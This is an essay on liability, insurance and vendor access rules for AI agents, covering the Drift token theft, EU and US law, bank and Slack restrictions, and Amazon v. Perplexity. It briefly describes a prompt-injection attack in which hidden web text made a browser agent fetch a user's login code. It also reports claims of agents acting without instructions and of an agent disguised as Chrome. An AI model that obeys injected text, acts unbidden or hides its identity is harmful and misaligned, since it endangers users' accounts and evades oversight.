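In August 2025 thieves used access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool for business websites, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, had kept the tokens so that Drift could save conversations and sales leads in its customers' Salesforce records.

The thefts ran from about 8 to 18 August. Google's threat researchers, who published the first detailed account, said that more than 700 organisations might have been exposed. The tokens gave access to customer accounts, sales opportunities, lists of users and support cases. As a website chat tool, Drift needed some of this data, but it had no obvious need for the full text of old support cases.

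The theft of the support cases did the most damage, because people paste passwords and keys into them when they ask for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It told its customers to treat anything they had shared with its support staff as compromised. Many of those customers had never used Drift and had no contract with Salesloft or Salesforce.

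The affected companies did most of the expensive work themselves, including finding out what the thieves had taken, replacing credentials and warning customers. Under terms like Salesforce's current ones, they had little chance of recovering the cost from Salesforce, because the data had left through an outside app. Some people whose data was stolen from Salesforce customers that year sued Salesforce. A contract's liability cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, but they still have to prove that the company owed them a duty and that its failure to meet that duty harmed them.

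Salesforce said that the problem didn't come from a flaw in its platform. As with Snowflake, this was true but irrelevant, because the platform could have limited how a stolen token could be used. Okta had restricted the internet addresses from which programs could connect to its Salesforce account, and reported that the thieves' attempts failed. Salesforce already offered this control, but customers had to know about it and set it up. Many of the victims were security companies, so lack of expertise can't explain why so few had used it.

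The companies acted quickly once they understood what was happening. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace, then cut off Salesloft's other products for about ten days. Google disabled Drift's connection to Workspace after finding that the thieves had also read mail in a small number of accounts. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. Salesloft, the agent provider, therefore lost the use of a product, a greater loss than that of Salesforce, the infrastructure vendor, which still had thousands of other apps.

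In September Salesforce also stopped most users from connecting outside apps that an administrator hadn't installed. This stricter default mainly addressed a separate series of thefts in which callers tricked employees into approving a malicious app. It wouldn't have stopped the Drift theft, because customers had approved Drift deliberately. In November 2025 Salesforce revoked the tokens of another outside company, Gainsight, and Google said that more than 200 Salesforce accounts might be affected. Three months after the Drift theft, Salesforce's emergency cutoff for apps worked well, but a stolen token could still open many customers' records.

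### European product liability

EU law is about to make some of these contract terms unenforceable. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and a contract can't exclude or limit that liability.

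However, only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes.

| Incident | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A personal agent destroys a family's photographs | Possibly, if a defect caused it |
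| An agent deletes a company's database | No, because a company can't claim |
| Thieves copy support cases through Drift | No, because copying doesn't destroy data |
| A shopping agent buys the wrong filter | No, because this is a purely financial loss |

The directive would therefore not have helped PocketOS or the companies that used Drift. People whose personal data leaks can seek compensation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, including from a vendor that broke its own duties under that law. But they have to show that they suffered harm, which most people would find difficult after the theft of an email address.

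The directive could matter more for personal agents. The old directive let people claim for property damage only above a €500 threshold, which the new one removes. If an agent destroys photographs that would cost €600 to recover, few people will sue over the loss, but EU law lets consumer organisations bring claims on behalf of many people at once. If 20,000 families had the same loss, the total would be €12 million.

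The directive also gives vendors a reason to make mistakes reversible. Under its introductory text, destroyed data doesn't necessarily count as a loss if the victim can recover it at no cost, for instance from a backup. An undo window that lets customers restore their data could therefore also remove the vendor's liability. This is a much more direct incentive than a fine, because the vendor can calculate how many claims the control would prevent.

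Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can make a company disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect that is likely but too technically complex for the claimant to prove. An audit log would often be the decisive evidence in such a case, so a vendor can no longer rely on poor records to protect it, as British banks once could.

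It is still unclear who would pay when one company's agent deletes the wrong folder in another company's storage service. The agent software may be defective because it made the deletion. The storage service might be defective too, if people were entitled to expect a warning or a way to undo the deletion. If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the two then divide it between themselves. A storage vendor with a large European business would have good reason to build the undo window instead of waiting for a court to decide.

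The starting date is also uncertain for cloud software, because a vendor may have launched its service in 2015 and changed it every week since. A substantially modified service can count as a new product, but courts will have to decide how large the change must be. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove claims against careless AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

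### Secure defaults as a legal duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates how companies design products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and any weakness that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

From then on, a product must have secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access and record relevant activity, though users can opt out of the recording. Its manufacturer must also provide free security updates. The rule on defaults has an exception for products tailored to a particular business customer. For the most serious breaches, regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor that followed these rules would have to make basic safe settings the default, rather than leave them for the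 few customers who look for them.

But the Act covers only part of the agent economy. It applies to products such as phone apps, browsers and other programs that people install, along with any remote service a product needs to work. This includes an agent that runs on a laptop, but generally not a service that customers use only through a website, such as Salesforce. Cloud companies come under a different law, NIS2, which requires them to manage security risks but is less specific about how they design each product.

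The two product laws reinforce each other where they overlap. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, a court will presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer that ships an unsafe default would then risk both a fine and claims from its users. This resembles the chip-card rule. But the Act doesn't mention agents' permission scopes, so much will depend on how regulators and standards bodies interpret "secure by default".

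### American contracts and a voluntary pledge

In the United States, the contract matters more. Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses and are reluctant to let a company sue for a purely financial loss that its contract deals with.

The biggest recent test of liability caps began in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta proceed with several claims, including gross negligence, for which caps often don't limit liability.

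If such claims succeed, vendors will have more reason to avoid extreme carelessness, such as sending an untested update to every customer at once. But confusing token permissions alone are unlikely to count as extreme carelessness. A small firm also couldn't afford the lawsuit, since legal fees could easily use up whatever it won for a $200,000 loss.

The law on agents is less settled. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing as a legal defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but this does not determine which company should pay. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, describes the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved. It expects some disputes to depend on what steps a developer documented to comply with the law. Developers therefore have a reason to keep records even before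 the rules are settled.

Instead of a general duty, the US government relied on a promise. In May 2024 CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies, and the number later passed 300. Signers agreed to try to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- wider use of MFA
- fewer default passwords
- fewer weaknesses of a common type
- faster installation of security updates by customers
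- a public policy for people who report weaknesses
- better public records of weaknesses
- better evidence for customers who suspect a break-in

The results are hard to compare because each company could choose its own measure. AWS reported that more than 750,000 root users, its most powerful accounts, registered for MFA between April and October 2024. But AWS had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, that it would start requiring MFA for some of these users. Snowflake missed its deadline under the pledge.

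The pledge may still have helped security staff at these companies argue for work already planned, because it gave them a date and a list that outsiders could check. But none of the seven goals concerns how much access an outside program gets, so a company could have met them all and still issued tokens as broad as Drift's. The goal on evidence comes closest, since better logs would have helped Drift's customers see what they had lost. Salesforce sells its most detailed event logs as an extra, much as Microsoft did before the 2023 break-in.

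### Whether cyber insurers changed behaviour

If the contract leaves a loss with the customer, the customer can insure against it. The insurer then has its own money at stake and can demand precautions. There is some evidence that this works for companies that buy cyber insurance.

After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices sharply and began to refuse applicants who didn't use multi-factor authentication (MFA). In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which had overstated its use of MFA, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. Applicants could see that a careless answer might leave them without cover when they needed it.

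In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells security products, 97% of organisations with cyber insurance said they had invested in their defences to improve their insurance position. The true figure is probably lower, because Sophos has a commercial interest in the result and respondents may exaggerate. But insurers' demands clearly led many companies to invest after they had ignored years of advice.

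It is harder to show that the demands prevented attacks. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers on insurance questionnaires with their claims. MFA was associated with fewer incidents only when a company used it for all its important systems and remote access. This suggests that some companies had met the demands without gaining much protection. As with Microsoft's figures, though, MFA may have looked more effective than it was because careful companies were more likely to use it.

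Insurers also have less power to impose requirements when they compete for customers. Cyber insurance prices fell after their peak in 2022, and an insurer that requires too much of a client can lose it to a rival with a shorter questionnaire.

An insurer's contract is with the infrastructure vendor's customer. The insurer can refuse to cover a firm that gives its agent broad access, but it can't make Salesforce offer an access token with narrower permissions. After paying a claim, the insurer can usually sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the rights that the customer had. If AWS owed the customer at most $4,800, it owes the insurer no more than that. Insurance therefore puts pressure on vendors mainly through customers, who may choose a different vendor to get cheaper insurance.

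An insurance discount could create that pressure. If a firm pays $5,000 a year for insurance and gets 5% off for using a host with an undo window, it saves $250, almost five times the $51 fee that covered the vendor's costs in the earlier example.

### Exclusions and new policies for agents

Most existing insurance policies don't mention AI agents. An insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistake under a cyber or professional liability policy that it priced before agents existed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage" and argues that most agent risk is now covered this way, without being priced. While that risk is unpriced, a careful firm and a reckless one may pay the same premium, so the insurance gives neither firm a reason to limit its agents.

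They support this with two surveys. In one, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and benefits if businesses decide their current policies are unsuitable.

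Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, produced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the customer, who then has more reason to want controls. But it offers no reward for adopting them, since the insurer refuses to cover careful firms too. Some firms will use agents less. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Lower use reduces vendors' sales, so exclusions could eventually push vendors to offer their own guarantees, as worries about copyright did.

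Other insurers sell coverage designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. AIUC wrote a standard, AIUC-1, that includes regular technical tests. In early 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs got insurance for its agents after being certified under the standard.

An insurer that certifies its own customers has a conflict of interest, but a less serious one than TRUSTe had. If the insurer keeps a good share of the risk, it has to pay the claims that result from a lax standard. A firm that only arranges policies and passes the risk to others loses less when its standard is lax.

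An encouraging precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers helped to found in 1894 because electricity was causing fires. Its tests became a normal requirement for electrical goods, so manufacturers had to meet its standards to sell their products, even though the insurers' contracts were with building owners. A standard for access tokens could affect infrastructure vendors in the same way. Current agent standards mostly test the company that supplies or deploys the agent, so they affect email providers, banks and cloud hosts only indirectly.

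### Setting a price without a loss record

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few claims for AI agents, and those go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may describe products that nobody uses any more.

They propose using performance tests instead, as cyber insurers do with simulated attacks. This would help, but tests are weakest for rare and expensive mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure. Statistically, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. Over 50,000 tasks a year, that allows for up to 15 serious failures, which would cost $3 million at $200,000 each. An agent with a perfect test score could therefore cause anything from no loss to a ruinous one. Real attackers will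 also try things that the test didn't include.

Some vendors also restrict testing. Salesforce forbids customers from benchmarking its service or monitoring how well it works. AWS allows benchmarks if the tester publishes enough detail for others to repeat them. Google Cloud lets customers run their own tests but not have a third party run them. An insurer that wants an independent comparison of vendors' controls may need each vendor's permission.

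Vendors could supply the evidence themselves. In 2021 Google Cloud began a programme with the insurers Allianz and Munich Re that let customers apply for cyber insurance with a report on their security settings. A similar report for agents might list which tokens grant broad access, which permissions an agent never uses, and whether deleted data is recoverable. The vendor would gain customers who want cheaper insurance, and the insurer would no longer have to rely on a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to require a technical report before they settle a large claim, which would make a good audit log worth money to the customer.

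Losses that hit many clients at once are the hardest to insure. Trout and colleagues write that three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in a day. They recommend that insurers exclude failures of these suppliers for now. A firm could therefore insure its invoice agent and find that the policy doesn't cover a failure of the underlying model.

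Hard limits make both problems easier. If an agent's card has a limit of $2,000 a month, an insurer doesn't need to know how often the agent fails, because the firm can't lose more than $24,000 a year through that card. If one fault hijacked the agents of 10,000 such firms, the losses on their cards in a month would be at most $20 million. Because insurers can price these capped losses, they have more reason to reward spending limits and tested backups than to reward a filter whose failure rate nobody knows.

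## When vendors block agents instead of limiting them

A vendor can also avoid paying for an agent's mistakes by blocking the agent. Blocking usually costs less than building a system of narrow permissions, and it can protect the vendor's income as well as its customers. Several large vendors blocked or restricted outside agents in 2025 and 2026. Most cited security as a reason, often with some justification.

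### What a vendor gains by refusing

The simplest benefit of safety controls is avoiding losses. A card issuer can decline a single risky purchase, but a vendor that can't tell safe agents from dangerous ones might block them all.

Vendors can also gain from blocking agents in ways unrelated to risk. Online shops sell advertising to brands that want shoppers to notice them, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest water filter makes that advertising worth less. A software company that sells its own agent benefits if rival agents can't reach the same data. A vendor that can refuse access can also charge for it, since many agents are useless without it.

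A bank's largest gain from blocking agents might be the deposits it keeps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a million customers, each with $5,000 in an account that pays no interest, and that it earns 3% a year by lending the money out. If a tenth of the customers let an agent move half their balance to a better account elsewhere, the bank loses $7.5 million a year. If it earns $300 a year from each customer overall, blocking agents pays for itself unless more than 25,000 customers, or 2.5%, leave because of it. Few people change banks over one missing feature, and they have little reason to move if the other large banks block agents too.

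The bank could keep most of that money without blocking agents completely. It could let them read balances but not make transfers, so customers would have to move their savings themselves. A bank that cared only about preventing theft might choose the same rule, so outsiders can't infer the bank's motive from the rule alone.

### The bank restrictions of autumn 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, that large US banks had found outside agents working inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted banks' call centers, and some appeared to act without instructions from the customer.

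The claim that agents acted independently is the most alarming of these and the hardest to assess. Mills relied mainly on unnamed sources and gave no count of incidents or losses. Many banks also can't tell whether a customer directed an agent, so an action that looks independent may be one the customer requested. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents even though its spokesperson said it had not observed any rogue ones. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his company was not having to block many agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

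The banks did not all restrict the same things.

| Bank | Access to accounts | Use of cards |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents can't move money or pay bills | Blocks agents that customers give a card number |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Agents already use its cards |
| Citi | Restricted | Agents already use its cards |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents blocked | No reported restriction |
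| Wells Fargo | Its terms allow it to block agents | No reported restriction |

The evidence on Wells Fargo is the thinnest. Mills names it among the banks racing to contain the risk, but not among those restricting agents. Beliūnas (2026), in the financial technology newsletter *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, counts it among the banks locking agents out.

A ban on shared passwords is easy to defend, since a bank can't limit an agent that logs in as the customer. The ban also protects customers more than the bank, because customers usually bear the loss.

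JPMorgan's rule goes further. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Dimon called it too risky to admit "just any outside agent", which leaves room for approved ones, and said JPMorgan was developing tools to manage the risk. Wurster said Schwab blocked agents to keep "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but control over the experience is at least partly commercial, because a customer who deals only with an agent never sees the products the brokerage promotes in its own app.

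In November JPMorgan was blocking purchases by agents whose users had typed in a Chase card number, while agents were already shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Bank of America and Citi keep agents away from deposits but still collect a fee when an agent buys something with their cards. Banks protecting their income would do this, but so would cautious banks, because a customer can dispute a card payment more easily than recover a transfer.

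Greed is a weaker explanation for JPMorgan's card block, since the bank gives up its fee on every purchase it refuses. The bank may expect fraud and disputes to cost more than the fees, but it may also worry about who will control the customer's choice of payment. Stripe gets agents' purchases through by issuing a one-time virtual card, and Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe's early lead has unsettled the card companies. Gazete Oksijen's *'Satın al' demenize gerek yok* (2026) describes both a contest over the future of consumer payments and a fear of fraud, returns and new legal liability.

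The approved way to get account data is read-only access. Mills reports that most banks already allow this or are moving towards it, and that they have long allowed it for budgeting programs such as Quicken. The invoice agent could then check whether a supplier had received its money, but a person would have to make each payment from the bank account.

The arrangements for agents to buy things by card are still being worked out. In December JPMorgan was in talks with technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). Beliūnas writes that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design an official means of access for Meta's agents. JPMorgan has a good commercial reason to reach a deal, because a customer who can't choose Chase will choose another card. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of consumers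 wanted to choose how they paid when an agent arranged a $300 purchase.

### The US rule on access to bank data

Banks have this much freedom partly because the United States has not settled who may demand a customer's data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to their own financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed a rule that would make banks share that data with any company the customer authorised, generally without charging the company.

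The rule required banks to share customers' data with outside companies, but a company could collect only what it reasonably needed for its service and had to ask the customer for permission again every year. Banks had to build an interface that didn't use the customer's password, and they could refuse access over specific security concerns. The rule covered only access to data, so it would not have required JPMorgan to carry out an agent's instruction to pay a bill.

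A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB announced the rule. They called the framework "fundamentally unsafe" in its handling of outside companies and objected to the ban on fees, according to Patomak's *CFPB Initiates New Rulemaking for Section 1033*. The Daily Upside's *CFPB Rewrites Open Banking Rule as Banks Feud with Fintechs* reports that the banking industry also feared having to give data to companies more vulnerable to data breaches.

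The banks had a fair complaint about liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* notes that the rule left existing payment rules to decide who paid after a fraud. A bank could therefore have had to give access to a company it didn't trust and then refund customers harmed by that company's carelessness. Liability works best when the party that pays can prevent the loss, as with the chip-card rule.

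Under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the 2024 rule in August 2025. Its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for evidence on who can act as a consumer's representative, whether banks can recover their costs, security, and privacy. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Seeks Comments on Bank Fees as Consumer-Data Rule Reworked* (2025) reports that this came after JPMorgan proposed charging outside companies for data. In October, a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finished its review.

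The question of who counts as a consumer's representative matters most for AI. The law covers a consumer's "agents, trustees, or representatives", where "agents" means people or companies with legal authority to act for someone else. Under the 2024 rule, this included any company a customer authorised. Banking groups want a narrower reading, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025). If the CFPB limited the right to those with a legal duty to put the customer first, such as trustees, most AI agent providers would have to negotiate with each bank.

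In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without publishing it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the CFPB handled fees.

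JPMorgan did not wait for the outcome, and by November 2025 it had signed contracts to charge the middlemen responsible for more than 95% of outside requests for its customers' data. It had a reasonable argument for charging something. According to an internal memo, these companies made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had started only 13% of them. A small fee per request would discourage a program from checking the same balance every hour. But JPMorgan's original proposal reportedly set higher fees for companies that used the data for payments, which compete with its cards. Those fees would have protected its card business whatever the motive, but they don't prove a commercial one, since payments carry more fraud risk than budgeting tools.

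### Slack and Salesforce

Business software companies have similar power over the records that agents read. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms in May 2025 to stop outside companies from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a company's applications, told its customers that the change would make it harder for them to use their own data.

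Slack also reduced how fast some outside apps can read conversations. A commercial app sold outside Slack's marketplace can make one request a minute for up to 15 messages, while an app that a customer builds for itself can make at least 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each. At those rates, reading ten million messages would take the commercial app about 463 days and the customer's own app under three and a half hours.

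Preventing bulk copies makes sense for security, because every company that stores a full copy of a customer's messages gives thieves another place to break in. The Drift theft three months later showed how much a thief can learn from stored business records. In October 2025 Slack announced a search interface that lets outside AI tools find relevant messages without keeping a permanent copy. This is a real safety control, and it would be enough for many tasks.

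But Slack's rules also hurt its competitors. A search tool that can't build its own index depends on Slack's search and can't easily rank a message against a document from another system. Server load doesn't explain the limit on how fast apps can read messages very well, since Slack lets a customer's own app read so much faster. Marketplace review offers some protection, because Slack can check who made an app before lifting the limit. Slack's terms still bar even reviewed apps from building a permanent index.

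In late 2025, Salesforce also reportedly raised the fees it charges some software companies for access to customers' records. George Fraser runs Fivetran, which copies data from Salesforce into other systems. He warned that customers might have to use Salesforce's own data product and agent instead of the ones they preferred. Fivetran would lose business if that happened, so Fraser is not neutral. But the incentive he describes is real, and it is stronger than Xero's because Salesforce sells an agent that competes with the companies paying the fees. Customers also have little say, even though they entered the records and pay for the service.

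### Amazon v. Perplexity

The clearest legal test of whether a vendor can keep out a customer's agent is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered its systems without permission and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that its agent had the same rights as the customer who sent it.

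A lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw the order out. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the judges considered the user, not Perplexity, to be visiting the site. They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

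Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The underlying lawsuit continues.

The judges decided only whether Amazon's chance of winning justified an early order, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar this traffic. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to help agents. Amazon and JPMorgan can still try to detect them, and their terms may let them close the accounts of customers who use agents.

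The court's reasoning resembles how banks treat an agent that uses a customer's password. In both cases, the law regards the agent's actions as the customer's own. This helped Perplexity gain access to Amazon's store, but it usually leaves bank customers to pay for their agents' mistakes.

Amazon had legitimate security concerns. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that hidden text on a web page could make Comet fetch a one-time login code from the user's email. An agent with that weakness could do a lot of damage inside a shopping account with a stored card. Amazon also had advertising revenue at stake. It earned more than $56 billion from ads in 2024, much of it from brands that pay to appear in search results.

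Blocking also gives providers a reason to disguise their agents. If disguised agents get through while identified ones are blocked, providers that identify their agents lose customers to those that don't. Shops then can't set special limits for agents because they can't tell which visitors are agents. Visa's signed agent credentials could solve this problem, but only if shops use them to admit agents as well as to block them. Banks face the same problem, since a customer with no approved way to connect an agent may share a password and hope the bank doesn't notice.

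### A model of who should control access

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat these disputes as a question about property and ask who should decide whether a customer may use an agent for something the customer could already do by hand. The right they describe would belong to the customer, who could withdraw the agent's access at any time. The agent would act openly as the customer's representative and could never do more than the customer's own account allowed.

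Their model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform (here, an infrastructure vendor). Each invests before anyone agrees on terms. The user designs ways of working with the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform improves its security and fraud detection. These investments are worth much less elsewhere, and the parties can't write a full contract for them in advance. The parties then bargain over the value they create together.

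Zhang and Xu divide that value by a rule called the Shapley value. If the three parties joined the deal one at a time, each would add some amount to the total. The rule gives each party that amount, averaged over all six possible orders. A party that can veto the deal adds a lot when it joins late, so it gets a large share.

Suppose an agent creates $120 of value if the user, the provider and the platform all cooperate. Under platform control, the platform can refuse, and the agent then creates nothing. Under user control, the law protects the user's right to use the agent, so the user and the provider can get $90 of value without the platform's help. The provider could also spend $12 on adapting its agent, which would add $30 of value in every case where the agent works.

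| | Platform control | User control |
|---|---|---|
| User's share of $120 | $40 | $55 |
| Provider's share | $40 | $55 |
| Platform's share | $40 | $10 |
| Provider's gain from spending $12 | $10 | $15 |

The $12 investment is worthwhile, since it creates $30. But under platform control the provider expects to collect only $10 of that, so it doesn't invest. Once the provider has spent the money, the platform can threaten to block it and demand part of the proceeds, which economists call hold-up. The user has the same problem, so they put less effort into setting up and monitoring the agent.

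User control fixes this but creates a safety problem, because the provider doesn't bear all the harm its agent can do. Suppose a security feature would cost the provider $12 and prevent $30 of damage, only $5 of it to the provider. The provider won't build the feature, and the platform can no longer require it. In the example, the platform's share also drops from $40 to $10, so it may have less reason to improve the security everyone depends on.

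Under Zhang and Xu's third regime, certified delegation, an agent that meets a verifiable standard gets protected access, and the platform can't refuse it merely because it is a machine. The standard would cover the user's authorisation, records, request limits, data use and security. The platform can still turn away an agent that fails the standard. In the example, the provider would build the security feature, because certification raises its share from $40 to $55. After paying $12 and saving $5, it ends up with $48 instead of $40.

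The main attraction of certification is that it rewards safety with access, which agent providers already want, so nobody has to measure the harm an agent might do to outsiders. Certification resembles Google's yearly security assessment for apps that read Gmail, except that Google sets its own standard and can change it at any time.

Zhang and Xu simulate all three regimes and find that certified delegation can waste less value than either of the other two. They describe the simulations as illustrations with chosen parameter values, not estimates of any real dispute. The model therefore shows how certification could work better, but not that it would have for Amazon or JPMorgan.

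They argue that user control does better when most of the value comes from the user and the agent, and that platform control does better when identity, privacy or harm to others matters most. By that logic, a bank has a stronger case than a shop for vetoing agents, and a stronger case for blocking an agent that makes payments than one that only reads data.

The hardest part would be running the certifier. TRUSTe's privacy seal shows the risk of a certifier earning its fees from the companies it approves. If the banks controlled the certifier, they could set a standard that only their partners could meet. Even without bad intent, an expensive standard would favor large agent providers, because small ones would have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

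### Agents that belong to their users, and the danger of forced entry

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) do not assume, as Zhang and Xu largely do, that an agent is loyal to its user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they argue that large platform companies will control most successful agents by default, because those companies already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover. Some may build agents mainly to stop a competitor's agent from drawing customers away.

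An agent that belongs to a platform could steer its user towards the platform's own products or towards sellers that pay for attention. People who let an agent shop for them would stop comparing products themselves, so they would be less likely to notice. An agent also learns its user's habits over years, which makes it much harder to leave than a website.

Kapoor and colleagues propose agents that act only for their users, running on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Such an agent could read a shop's listings and show its user the useful parts without the advertising or the tracking. They want three changes to make this possible:

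- public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own
- open standards for safety and for connecting different systems
- regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors

The third change is the most directly relevant to vendors' incentives. A shop that depends on advertising revenue won't willingly admit an agent that removes the ads. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, customer demand for loyal agents won't be enough to get them access, however safe they become.

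But giving outside agents a right of access wouldn't guarantee that they are loyal to their users. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves. A customer who avoids Amazon's recommendations by using another company's agent might get that company's recommendations instead.

There is also a serious case against forcing vendors to open their systems. Marchand (2026), in *Your bank data are being stolen*, argues that the 2024 rule on bank data exposed consumers to identity theft by making banks share information with middlemen. The courts suspended that rule before banks had to comply, so it can't have caused many thefts. But the underlying worry is sound, because customers who authorise a careless company consider only part of the harm it could do. Besides putting their own money at risk, they make work for the bank's fraud staff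 and give criminals an account through which to move other people's money.

An agent that runs on the user's own laptop makes this even harder, because the bank can't inspect the laptop and no company is responsible for the agent if something goes wrong. Hard limits enforced by the bank would help. A token that only allows payments of up to $200 to existing suppliers is fairly safe even if the agent is hijacked. So security is a strong reason not to make banks accept agents with full access, but a much weaker reason not to make them offer a narrow token.

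### Telling a safety rule from a commercial one

Vendors' conduct is a better guide to their motives than their public statements. A vendor that blocks agents for commercial reasons can cite security, which sounds better and may also be a real reason.

| What to check | Fits a safety motive | Fits a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own agent | Works under the same limits | May do what outside agents may not |
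| What the block covers | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions that cost the vendor revenue |
| How an agent gets in | By meeting published requirements | By a private deal |
| Fees | Follow the cost of serving requests | Are higher for competitors |

Amazon does badly on the first test. In 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, a feature in which its own agent buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Small retailers complained in early 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon let them opt out, whereas Perplexity kept sending its agent after Amazon had objected. But Amazon evidently didn't think an agent always needs a shop's permission in advance.

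The same test has to be applied more carefully to Slack. Slack's own search uses an index of every message, which outside companies aren't allowed to build. But Slack has to store those messages anyway, so its index doesn't expose them to theft from a second company. A fairer comparison is whether an outside agent can find the same messages as quickly as Salesforce's agent and do as much with them. If it can't, the limits protect Salesforce's business as well as security.

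The banks' security argument is stronger when judged by what they block. Most are letting agents read balances while restricting transfers, which are more dangerous. A bank could strengthen its case by letting agents make small payments to people the customer has already paid, since these would carry little risk of theft. If it refused even those payments while its own agent made them, security would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

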